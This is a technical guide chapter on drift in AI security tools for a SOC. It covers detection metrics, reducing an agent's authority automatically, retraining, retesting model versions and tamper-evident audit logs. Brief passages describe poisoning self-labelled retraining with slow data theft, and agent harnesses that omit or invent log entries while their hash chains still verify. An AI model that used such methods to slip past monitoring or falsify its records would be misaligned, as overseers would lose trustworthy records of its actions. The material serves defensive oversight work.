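The tests that justify letting a tool act reflect the attacks, the network and the tool as they were on the test dates. Drift is a change in any of these three that can make the test results misleading. An owner who approved automatic isolation in January, after 300 correct actions in a row, needs a way to tell in July whether the tool would still pass.

### Four causes of falling accuracy

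Attackers change their methods. Saul and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on Windows files from September 2019. A month later it missed 3.6% of the malware from families it had already seen (a family is a group of malicious programs with a common origin). By September 2020 it missed 15.3%. Over the same period, the share of malware that came from families new to it rose from 3% to 15%.

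Legitimate software and behaviour also change. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that SentinelOne's software kept blocking Google's Antigravity coding tool as ransomware. The user suspects that Antigravity's AI agents caused this by creating many files quickly and running commands automatically. This is one user's guess, but ransomware does much the same, and a detector trained on older software may have had no examples of harmless programs that behave this way.

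A data feed can be faulty, like the reputation feed behind the false alarms SentinelOne reported in February 2026. Data can also stop arriving. Elastic, another security vendor, warns that analysts lose telemetry when employees upgrade to a version of macOS that their security software doesn't yet support. A laptop that sends a tool no records triggers no alerts from it, so the laptop looks safe.

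The tool itself can change, through a new model, an edited prompt or a different threshold. Google withdrew the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro during an experiment by Saul and colleagues, who finished it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A SOC whose agent runs on a hosted model can also have its model replaced this way. An administrator who lowers a threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 because of one missed attack also changes the error rate for every other alert.

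Tool changes and feed outages usually have an exact start time. A SOC can find it by storing the model version, prompt version and threshold with every verdict, and by counting the records that arrive from each source. Changes in attackers' behavior are harder to date because they tend to be gradual and unannounced.

### A routine update that looked like malware

Apple released macOS Tahoe 26.6 on 27 July 2026. According to N-able's *Known Issue*, SentinelOne's Static AI engine, which classifies files without running them, then flagged parts of the new operating system as malware, including the App Store and the programs behind the login window and search index. Affected Macs became unstable, and N-able told customers to postpone the update.

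SentinelOne planned first to exclude the affected files everywhere by hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and then to release a permanent fix in a new version of its Mac software. In the meantime, SonicWall's *Capture Client* recommended that customers who had upgraded, or soon would, override a policy setting. An exclusion by hash covers only the exact files on the list. If Apple's next update rebuilt those files, they would have new hashes and could set off the same alarms.

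A company could not have predicted this from the tool's record up to June. It could have seen 1,000 correct verdicts on its Macs and then dozens of wrong ones in an afternoon, all about the same few files. But a SOC can choose when its machines upgrade, so it can first install each new version on a few test machines, with the tool in audit mode, and look at what the tool would have blocked.

### Data drift and concept drift

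Let x stand for what a tool can observe about an event, such as a file's contents or the time of a login. Let y stand for the truth, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for anything harmless. The probability of a particular combination is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here P(x) is how often events of that kind occur, and P(y | x) is the chance that an event of that kind is, or isn't, an attack. The two main types of drift are:

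- **Data drift:** P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x), while P(y | x) stays the same.
- **Concept drift:** P_old(y | x) ≠ P_new(y | x).

When a company lets its staff work from home, logins from unfamiliar addresses become more common, although each one may be as harmless as before. This change in the inputs is called data drift. Concept drift occurs when alerts look the same but the share that come from attacks changes. For example, attacks might cause 1% of the alerts about a remote-support program, then 20% if criminals adopt the program. A tool that keeps classifying these alerts as it did before will then be wrong much more often.

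The macOS case is closest to data drift, because new harmless files appeared and the engine misjudged them. Data drift does the most damage when the new inputs are unlike anything in the tool's training data.

In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider concept drift more damaging and harder to observe, since it can leave the inputs looking unchanged. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example from outside security, in which a simulation weakened the link between one input and the outcome without changing the inputs. A classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but two standard input monitors did not reliably raise an alarm.

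Definitions of drift vary. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines concept drift as any change in P(x, y), which includes data drift. A buyer should therefore ask which quantity a vendor's "drift monitoring" tracks.

### How fast accuracy falls

Published measurements of drift differ. *EMBER2024* (2025), which introduced a large dataset of malicious and harmless files, found that classifiers stayed accurate on files that first appeared 1–12 weeks after the training data ended. *AsmRAG* (2026) followed a classifier of the same general type for longer and found that its F1 fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

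Android detectors have done worse. *Moirae* (2026) reports that a detector trained on apps dated 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 but 61.5% accurate on apps from 2021. Alharbi and Syed cite an Android classifier whose F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months.

Average accuracy can stay high even when a detector starts failing on one malware family. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, used the EMBER2024 data to train small decision trees that separate one malware family from harmless files. They retrained the trees every two months and tested them on the following two months. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four families but dropped to 60% for the wacatac family in the middle of the year. If wacatac made up 5% of a SOC's cases, overall accuracy would fall only from 98% to about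 96%. The trees used just ten features, so a commercial detector would probably lose less accuracy.

The timing of that drop is uncertain. Kalný and colleagues ordered files by the build date stored in each file (the compile timestamp), after discarding about 10% whose dates looked inconsistent. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared these timestamps in the same dataset with the dates the files first appeared on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, and found substantial disagreement for both harmless and malicious files. Raff and Kapoor also trained models to estimate the first-seen date, but none could put the files in a useful order.

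Network intrusion detectors can fail within weeks. Michel and colleagues trained one on two days of traffic from July 2016 and tested it on the following month. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for random guessing. Scores averaged 0.93 when the training and test data came from the same period. At one point in August, the detector trained only on the July data scored 0.03. A model trained on the period just before that point scored only 0.05, so the age of the training data can't explain the whole drop.

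When Zha and colleagues created drift in a public benchmark by adding new kinds of attack, a detector's recall fell from 99.98% to 40.3%. In a large company's real traffic from early 2026, recall fell less, from 95.0% to 89.1% between the earlier and later months. Even this smaller decline more than doubled the share of attacks missed, from 5% to 11%.

### Why the direct measure comes late

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if it raises a model's average error too far above its level on the original data. An owner needs to know when this happens, but measuring the error requires labelled cases, for which someone has established the correct answer.

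An analyst may label a false alarm within an hour, but a missed intrusion may be discovered only months later, when the attacker demands a ransom. On simulated data in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a monitor for concept drift needed 1,300 cases to detect a change when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. At 200 alerts a day, a ten-day wait for labels would delay detection from about a week after the change to more than two weeks.

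Labels also mainly cover what the tool flagged, because analysts investigate those cases. Suppose a tool catches 95 of 100 attacks in May and raises five false alarms. In June it catches 60 of 100 and raises three. Its precision is about 95% in both months, so a report based on investigated alerts would not show that the tool was missing more attacks. The fall from 100 alerts to 63 might be mistaken for a drop in attacks.

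Research data can have the same gap. Zha and colleagues used traffic from a company whose existing security system supplied the labels, which experts then checked. If the experts looked mainly at what the system had flagged, the attacks it missed would be labelled harmless.

### Looking for missed attacks

To find missed attacks, analysts have to re-examine alerts that the tool closed. Suppose it closed 10,000 last month, and analysts recheck a random 300 without finding an attack. The team can then say with 95% confidence that attacks make up no more than about 1% of the closed alerts, but that could still mean as many as 100 missed attacks. To lower that limit to ten, analysts would have to recheck about 2,600 alerts and find no attacks. At ten minutes per alert, that would take more than 430 hours.

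Targeted sampling focuses on alerts where mistakes are likelier, such as those that scored just below the threshold, those on which two tools disagreed, and those from newly installed software. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 closed alerts fall into these groups. Analysts recheck 200 of them and find four attacks, which suggests about ten among the 500. They use the other 100 checks on a random sample of the remaining 9,500 and find no attacks, which still allows for about 280 missed attacks there. Targeting finds more attacks for the same work, but the team learns less about the remaining alerts, so it should always keep some of the sample random. It also has to record how it chose each alert, or it can't turn the counts into estimates.

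Planted test attacks avoid the wait for labels, because the team already knows which events are attacks. Suppose the team repeats the same 20 attacks every week, and a tool that usually catches 19 catches only 13. The attacks haven't changed, so the drop points to a change in the tool, its data or its surroundings. A second set, which the team updates as attackers adopt new methods, shows whether the tool is keeping up with them. Harmless files can be used in the same way to test for false alarms. A standing collection that includes every new build of macOS could have exposed the Tahoe problem on the first day.

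A vendor could tune its tool to recognise planted attacks. Of these methods, only random checks of closed alerts can reveal a kind of attack nobody expected.

### Warning signs that need no labels

Labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so most monitoring relies on substitutes. Alharbi and Syed's plan for ranking suspicious files shows how a team might use several together. They compare each week's files and scores with a fixed reference period from before the test, and they set the alarm levels in advance. They haven't yet shown that the alarms go off before measured accuracy falls.

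#### Scores and the population stability index

The simplest check compares the tool's current scores with those from the reference period. The population stability index (PSI) turns the comparison into one number. The team divides the scores into bands, and for each band takes the old share e and the new share a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose a tool closes alerts in its lowest band, sends the middle band to analysts and isolates machines in the top band.

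| Band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 90% | 84% | 0.004 |
| Send to analyst | 8% | 10% | 0.004 |
| Isolate automatically | 2% | 6% | 0.044 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.053 |

The index is about 0.05. Many teams set the first warning at 0.1, and *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.2 as the standard industry alarm, so the index would trigger neither. But the share of alerts that lead to automatic isolation has tripled. With 10,000 alerts a week, that means 600 isolations instead of 200. If the number of real attacks among them has stayed at 190, precision has fallen from 95% to 32%. The owner should therefore set a separate alarm for the number of automatic actions.

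A fixed alarm level also ignores the number of cases. Even when nothing has changed, chance alone gives an average index of about

(number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the numbers of new and old cases. With three bands and 10,000 cases in each period, this is 0.0004, so the shift in the table is over 100 times larger than chance would explain. With ten bands, 50 new cases and a large reference set, it is about 0.18. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 300 a day, it raised none.

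The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works better here because it accounts for sample size. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 6 percentage points in the table. With 10,000 cases in each period, any gap above about 2 points is statistically significant. However, a very busy SOC will get alarms about shifts too small to matter.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

PSI usually checks one quantity at a time. It can miss a change in combinations, such as night-time logins and administrator logins that are each as common as before but now often coincide. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a similarity function, called a kernel, and takes

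MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.59, the result is zero and the two groups look alike. If the average similarity between old and new cases drops from 0.59 to 0.50, the result rises to 0.18. Whether 0.18 warrants an alarm depends on how large the result gets when the same cases are regrouped at random.

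How well MMD detects drift depends heavily on the choice of kernel. When Singh shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years, MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, probably because age was only one of 14 inputs. A team that uses MMD should first inject a change it would care about and check that MMD detects it.

#### Confidence-based rejection

Some tools can leave a case unclassified if it looks too unfamiliar. The tool measures how unusual the case is for its predicted class, then compares the result with those for past cases set aside for this purpose. If a file labelled hostile is more unusual than 990 of 1,000 known hostile files, only 1% of them are at least as unusual, so a tool with a 5% cut-off would reject the file and pass it to a person. A rise in the share of rejected cases, say from 5% to 15%, is a sign of drift.

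Rejection rates are a weak sign of a coming change in accuracy. Kalný and colleagues compared the two in tests of classifiers that tell malware families apart, measuring rejection rates in one period against the change in accuracy in the next. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.23 for one version of the method and −0.08 for another. Their own best measure, which tracks changes in a classifier's rules, reached 0.42, but no measure worked for every family.

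#### Disagreement and overrides

When two tools judge the same case and disagree, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 3% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 3%, so one of them is wrong at least 1.5% of the time. The classifier that Saul and colleagues trained deteriorated after about eight months, while their rules based on program behaviour held fairly steady. A SOC running both would probably have seen them disagree more often well before it had labels. But two tools that rely on the same faulty feed can both be wrong and still agree.

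The override rate, the share of actions that people refuse or reverse, takes no extra work to collect. A sudden rise deserves attention, but a steady rate is only weak evidence that errors haven't increased. If approvers rejected 12% of correct proposals and 46% of wrong ones, as analysts did in Bono's phishing trial, and the share of wrong proposals rose from 2% to 10%, the override rate would rise only from 12.7% to 15.4%. A SOC with 100 proposals a month could easily mistake that rise for chance.

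### Alarms without lost accuracy

All of these substitutes can also raise an alarm when the tool has not lost accuracy. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that the inputs in a fraud dataset had shifted over time, but a classifier trained on the earliest period showed no statistically significant loss of performance on later data. Oda simulated data drift with no concept drift, and the unchanged model stayed 89.4% accurate. Retraining it with 2,000 new labels raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

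The company traffic studied by Zha and colleagues is a less clear-cut case. In the group of traffic that had changed most, the share of unusual cases rose from 0.9% to 18.7%, while the unchanged detector's F1 for attacks fell from 92.7% to 90.5%. The alarm was justified, since the share of attacks the detector missed doubled, but the rise in unusual cases was a poor measure of how much performance had dropped.

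An alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels quickly. The SOC whose isolations tripled can first check its change log and data feeds, which takes minutes. Analysts can then investigate a random sample of 59 of the 600 isolations. If all 59 are correct, the error rate is probably below 5% and the SOC is facing a real wave of attacks. If the 600 still include only 190 real attacks, about 40 of the 59 will be wrong, and the analysts will see the problem well before they finish the sample.

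## Responding to drift

After a drift alarm, a team has to confirm that the change is real, find its cause, reduce the tool's authority, repair the tool, retest it and restore its authority. This order works when the tool's actions are easy to reverse. When a wrong action could do serious damage, software should automatically reduce the tool's authority before the team confirms the change.

### Reducing authority before anyone knows the cause

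Take the SOC whose automatic isolations rose from 200 to 600 a week. The tool's precision may still be 95%, or it may have fallen to 32%. Analysts may need a day to find out which, and during that day the agent could isolate the payment server from the earlier examples. A wrongful isolation there costs $500,000, and waiting five minutes for approval costs $100,000 if the attack is real. The expected costs per alert are:

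| | Agent acts alone | Agent waits five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision is still 95% | $25,000 | $95,000 |
| Precision has fallen to 32% | $340,000 | $32,000 |

Reducing authority after a false alarm costs an extra $70,000 per alert, while leaving it in place after a genuine alarm costs an extra $308,000. Reducing authority is therefore better if the chance that precision has fallen exceeds 70 / (70 + 308), or about 19%.

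By the same calculation, the agent should still isolate laptops at once, perhaps with a lower hourly cap. Even at 32% precision, doing so has an expected cost of $136 per laptop, against $6,400 for waiting. Reducing the agent's authority over the server would also make matters worse if nobody is on call to approve its actions. Slow approval would then cost $2 million in a real attack, so at 32% precision, waiting has an expected cost of $640,000 per alert, against $340,000 if the agent acts alone.

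The SOC loses some protection in any case. Approving 600 isolations at four minutes each takes 40 hours, one analyst's full working week, and some attacks will spread while isolations await approval. A milder automatic step, such as blocking the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses, preserves part of the protection. If the tool has started missing attacks, the SOC has to stop it from closing alerts in the affected category and send those alerts to analysts, because taking away the tool's power to isolate machines does nothing to find the missed attacks.

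Kang and colleagues propose suspending an agent's authority over a class of critical assets after repeated false positives on those assets. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a similar mechanism at a large cloud provider, where AI agents repair network faults. If the agents' failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold, software reduces their authority for that category only. A spike in failures across all categories can put the whole system into advisory mode. Malik reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, but doesn't publish the thresholds. Unlike network faults, attackers also try to deceive the agent.

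Reducing autonomy and restoring it need different rules, because an unnecessary reduction is usually easier to correct than an unwarranted increase. Under the design in *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), autonomy can be reduced without authorisation, but a person must authorise each increase.

A reduction in an agent's authority also has to apply to actions already in the queue. An agent might queue 40 isolations at 2:00 and lose its authority at 2:05. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a method that gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and checks that number again just before an action takes effect. An isolation authorised under version 41 fails the check once version 42 is in force. Shajari has tested this method only in simulated financial trading.

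### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

A quick way to narrow down the cause of drift is to rerun last month's alerts through today's tool, using the data as it stood then. If the verdicts differ from the original ones, the tool has changed. If they match, the team should look for changes in the incoming data, the company's own software and the attackers' behavior. Grouping the wrong verdicts by file, program and log source often shows which of these has changed.

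| Repair | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The tool still scores most attacks above harmless activity | Raising it to stop false alarms misses more attacks |
| New labels for selected cases | New software or attacks confuse the tool | Experts' time is expensive, and the selection may overlook a new kind of attack |
| Full retraining | Much of the old training data is out of date | New errors appear in cases the tool used to get right |
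| Return to an older version | An update caused the problem | The older version lacks recent detections, or the vendor has withdrawn it |

A new threshold takes minutes to set, but it would not have helped with the macOS update if the engine gave Apple's files the same scores as malware. In active learning, the second repair, experts label the cases from which the tool should learn most, usually those least like its training data, and the tool is then retrained on them. Saul and colleagues found that, over the year after its training data, a conventional classifier missed 6.4% of malware without updates and 4.2% with monthly ones. Their combined system, which also used behaviour rules and a language model, missed 3.6% without retraining. Adding a different kind of evidence may therefore work as well as retraining, though the language model's training data may have included reports about some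 of that malware.

Most customers can't retrain a vendor's classifier, but they can change thresholds, exclude particular files, add their own rules and press the vendor to fix what remains.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Teams that retrain have to decide when. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared three policies: never retraining, retraining after every batch of new files, and retraining only when a detector signals drift. They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. In each test, a classifier had to tell two families apart, with the files of one arriving in date order. The 20 ordered pairs of families and four types of classifier gave 80 tests for each policy. They ran the third policy's 80 tests once with each of three drift detectors, for 400 experiments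 in all.

Their new detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns from unlabelled examples and draws a boundary around most of them. It draws the boundary around one batch of 50 files and calculates

r = files outside the boundary / files inside it

If five files fall outside the boundary, r is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 files of the next batch fall outside the same boundary, r rises to 15/35, or 0.43. The change of 0.32 would exceed a threshold of 0.2, so the detector would signal drift, the classifier would be retrained, and the detector would draw a new boundary. The other two detectors used maximum mean discrepancy and a measure of how cleanly the files separate into clusters.

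A small neural network gave the best results with regular retraining:

| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| When clusters changed | 94.8% | 58% |
| When the one-class detector signalled drift | 94.9% | 65% |
| When maximum mean discrepancy signalled drift | 93.8% | 69% |
| After every batch | 96.7% | None |

The largest family has 155 batches. At the one-class detector's average rate, it would need about 54 retrainings instead of 154. Each retraining used 30 newly labelled files from the changing family, so the number of labels would fall from 4,620 to about 1,620. Berruz Chungata and colleagues call the accuracy comparable to that of constant retraining, but the error rate was about one and a half times as high, at 5.1% instead of 3.3%.

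A SOC can draw only limited conclusions from these experiments. The data included no harmless apps, so the experiments can't show how retraining affects false alarms. The files date from 2005 to 2020, and the second family in each pair never changed. The researchers also assumed that correct labels were available immediately.

The researchers tuned every classifier on the same files they used to score it, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The tuning didn't affect all the policies quite equally, though they argue that it did. The classifier that was never retrained gained from it only on the first batch, while the constantly retrained one gained on every batch, which may explain some of the gap between 82.5% and 96.7%. The study also lacks a comparison with a simple schedule that retrains after every third batch, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from detecting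 drift and how much from retraining 54 times.

### Training a tool on its own verdicts

Labels take a lot of work to produce, so some published methods let the tool supply them. One is MORPH, a malware-detection method that Berruz Chungata and colleagues mention but did not test. It retrains a neural network partly on pseudo-labels, which are the network's own classifications.

Retraining a tool on its own verdicts can work when most of its verdicts on the new data are right, but under drift they may not be. Suppose 100 files from a new malware family arrive and the tool labels 60 of them harmless. If all 100 go into the training data with those labels, the next version trains on 60 wrong labels and 40 right ones, and may miss more of the family than before. The tool would still score very well against its own labels. Keeping only the most confident verdicts removes some errors but leaves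 any that the tool made with high confidence.

An attacker can exploit the same loop by poisoning the data. Someone with a foothold in the network could copy a few files to an unusual server each night, too few to cause an alert. After several weeks of "harmless" verdicts, retraining would make the copying part of normal behaviour, and the attacker could then copy much more.

Analysts' verdicts are safer labels for retraining, but they are less independent of the tool if the analysts saw its answer first, because of automation bias. A team should therefore record where each label came from. It should also retest every new version on cases that people judged without seeing any verdict, and keep those cases out of the training data.

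### Retesting a language-model agent

Version pinning prevents some unplanned changes to an agent. The team has the agent call a dated snapshot of a model instead of a general name that the provider can point at a newer one. The team should also fix the versions of the prompt, thresholds, tools and any reference documents the agent consults. Providers eventually retire old snapshots, so pinning only postpones a model change.

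After a change, the team reruns a fixed set of past incidents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing so automatically after any change to the model, prompts or document retrieval, and after major changes to the documents themselves. The new answers need not match the old ones word for word, but the team checks them for new errors before accepting or reversing the change.

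The choice of model can greatly affect an agent's performance. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, ran one agent design with five openly available models on the same 300 alerts. F1 ranged from 0.098 to 0.952, and the best model was much smaller than two of those it beat. The best model's totals of right and wrong verdicts matched those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, but the two disagreed on two alerts. A team that compared only totals would have missed this difference. *CASPER* (2026) favours comparing groups of similar cases, a level between single cases and an overall average. For a SOC, the groups might be phishing, stolen accounts and server alerts.

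The set should include every incident the agent once got wrong, harmless events that resemble attacks, and cases with missing logs. Tsegai and colleagues found that one simpler agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. A broken log source could therefore make an agent dismiss alerts about real attacks.

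Old incidents are hard to rerun because the systems the agent queried have since changed. *Chronicle* (2026) describes replaying recorded runs so that a developer can change one component and hold everything else fixed. But a recording has no result for a query that the new version makes and the old one never did. Tsegai and colleagues instead loaded four days of old logs into a working SIEM, where an agent could search for anything.

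One run per incident isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of one software package for security flaws. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together the scans flagged 243 locations, but only 56 of these appeared in all ten. Turning the model's randomness setting down to zero doesn't eliminate the variation. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), 11 of 200 security classifications still changed between runs, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the prompt.

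Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency with

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task correctly. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Since an agent that is always wrong also scores 1, the team needs accuracy as well. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

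For actions that could do serious harm, the team should also look at the worst run. If an agent wrongly isolates the payment server in 10% of runs on some incident, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault. That chance falls to 35% with ten runs and to less than 5% with 29. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends extra runs where mistakes are more serious.

### When the vendor changes the model without notice

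*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models to outside software. All nine give their models dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publicly list which snapshot each general name currently points to. None lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one the company tested. One DeepSeek name stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

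Undisclosed changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. That method needs the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, while *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers one that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which a tiny change in the model noticeably shifts the mix of answers, then repeats those prompts.

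A SOC that buys a finished product usually can't query the model inside it, but it can feed the product the same test alerts every day. If the verdicts shift by more than they normally vary between runs, something has changed, even if the SOC can't tell what. The SOC should treat the product as a new version by requiring approval again for disruptive actions, rerunning the past incidents, and asking the vendor what changed and whether the old version is still available. If the vendor won't answer, the earlier test results no longer justify letting the product take those actions without approval.

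The contract should require notice, perhaps 30 days, before any change to the model, the prompt, the decision thresholds or the tools an agent can call. Abraham and Bucknall's list of changes worth disclosing adds safety filters, document retrieval and the routing of requests between models. The notice should include a version number that also appears on every verdict, and the vendor's results before and after the change for each type of action. The customer also needs the right to keep the old version until it finishes its own tests.

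Vendors can't give 30 days' notice of urgent fixes or of detection updates that go out several times a day, so same-day notice is reasonable for the fixes and a running log for the updates. The vendor also needs matching terms with its own model supplier so that it receives the warnings it has to pass on. Customers should check that the vendor's terms allow them to run the tests, since six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit or may discourage benchmarking.

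### A monitoring record

A monitoring record sets out in advance what will happen after each kind of alarm. This invented example covers an agent that closes harmless alerts and normally isolates 200 laptops a week, at up to 12 an hour. The agent may also isolate the payment server without approval, though an approver is always on call.

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Automatic reduction |
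|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop isolations | More than 300 in seven days | SOC manager | Check 59 cases within 24 hours | Cap falls to four an hour; server isolation needs approval |
| Wrongful server isolations | One | Head of payments | Find the cause within two working days | Server isolation needs approval |
| Planted attacks caught each week | 16 or fewer of 20 | Head of detection | Find the cause within two working days | Agent stops closing alerts of the types it missed |
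| Records from each log source | None for 15 minutes | Logging engineer | Restore the source within an hour | Agent stops closing alerts that depend on the source |
| Model or prompt version | Any version the team hasn't tested | Agent's technical owner | Rerun past incidents within 48 hours | Server isolation needs approval |

If an owner misses a deadline, the agent drops to advice only for the affected action, provided somebody is available to take over.

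Thresholds have to tolerate some chance variation, or staff will learn to ignore the alarms. Suppose a team plants 20 attacks each week, and the alarm goes off if the agent catches 16 or fewer. If the agent has a 95% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others, the alarm will go off in about one week in 63. If the chance falls to 65%, the alarm will go off in 96% of weeks.

Suppose the count of laptop isolations passes 300 at 2 a.m. on a Wednesday. The software lowers the cap, requires approval for actions on the payment server and calls the SOC manager. By mid-morning, analysts have checked 30 cases and found that 20 were wrong. All 20 involved a remote-support program that the IT department installed on Monday. Criminals use the same program, so the team excludes only the company's signed copy, and only when it connects to the company's support server.

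The team then adds the 20 false alarms to its set of past incidents and reruns the whole set. It keeps the low cap until the agent has made 59 correct isolations in separate incidents, which takes at least two days at the normal rate. The SOC manager can then restore the cap of 12. Actions on the payment server still need approval until the head of payments has seen the agent handle planted server incidents correctly.

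## Reconstructing a wrong action and allocating responsibility

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes isolate the wrong server. The accountable owner then has to explain what the agent did, why, and who could have prevented it. Most of the evidence has to exist before the incident, because investigators can't recover a score or a prompt that nobody stored.

### What to record for each action

The hospital whose agent isolated a records server during a migration would need something like this invented record:

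| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | One administrator's account copied 412,000 files in an hour; a search of the change calendar at 01:52 found no entry |
| Versions | Dated model snapshot; prompt 14; envelope 6 |
| Score | 0.91, against a threshold of 0.85 |
| Alternatives | Suspend the account; call the on-call engineer |
| Command | Isolate the records server, sent at 01:53 from the agent's own account |
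| Approver | Nobody for this action; the head of security operations approved envelope 6 in March |
| Override | The on-call engineer tried at 02:05 but lacked permission; a colleague released the server at 06:40 |
| Outcome | No attack; wards without records for 4 hours 47 minutes |

The calendar search is easy to leave out of the record because it found nothing. Without it, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had ignored the calendar or relied on an incomplete one, and those faults need different repairs. Rejected plans belong in the record for a similar reason, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging them, along with how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. The record should also keep events in order, since *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps rather than a single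 action. At the hospital, each step looks defensible on its own, but everything after 01:52 depended on an empty search result.

Kang and colleagues measure evidence completeness as the share of required items that are available when an incident happens, and set a default pass mark of 95%. A record missing one of ten items fails, but a record missing one of 20 passes, even if the missing item is the command itself. A team should therefore name a few items that every record must include.

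Inputs often contain personal data, so *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, stores a fingerprint of each input instead of the input itself. An investigator can use the fingerprint to confirm that a file is the one the agent saw, but can't rerun the case from it. To allow reruns, the SOC also needs to keep the inputs, in a separate store with tighter access.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

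The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can in practice find another text that gives the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also covers the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code for entry n. Real codes are much longer than these invented ones:

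| Entry | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verdict: stolen password, score 0.91 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2. Command: isolate the records server | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3. Colleague releases the server | b40a | 19d3 |

Suppose somebody later changes the score to 0.99 to make the isolation look better justified. The code for entry 1 becomes, say, 5f88, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

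Someone who controls the whole log can also recalculate every later code, and the forged chain will then pass the check. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, addresses this by letting operators copy the latest code to outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. If the hospital's auditor received 19d3 at seven that morning, the auditor can detect a forged chain that ends in any other code. The design also allows old personal data to be erased without breaking the chain, because the codes cover fingerprints of the data rather than the stored data.

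### A sealed log can still be false

A hash chain protects log entries only after they are written. It can't show that the entries are true or that the log is complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Hearsay*. They made one agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, omit a reply from the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A second log, written by a separate process that the harness couldn't alter, exposed the omission or invention in every run.

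They also found gaps they had not planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the logs from one widely used harness, run as released, left out calls the model had made but still looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered logs. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs, panels of three people spotted 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One AI reader spotted 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, a mechanical comparison with a second log detected 64 of 66 alterations. The tasks took at most seven minutes each, so comparing logs from a busy SOC may be harder.

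A SOC already has much of what it needs for a second log. The EDR console records each isolation and the identity system records each disabled account, independently of the agent's log. The team should check each log for actions missing from the other. If the console shows 13 isolations and the agent's log shows 12, either the agent's log is incomplete or somebody else used the agent's account. This ambiguity is a good reason never to share that account. The Five Eyes guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

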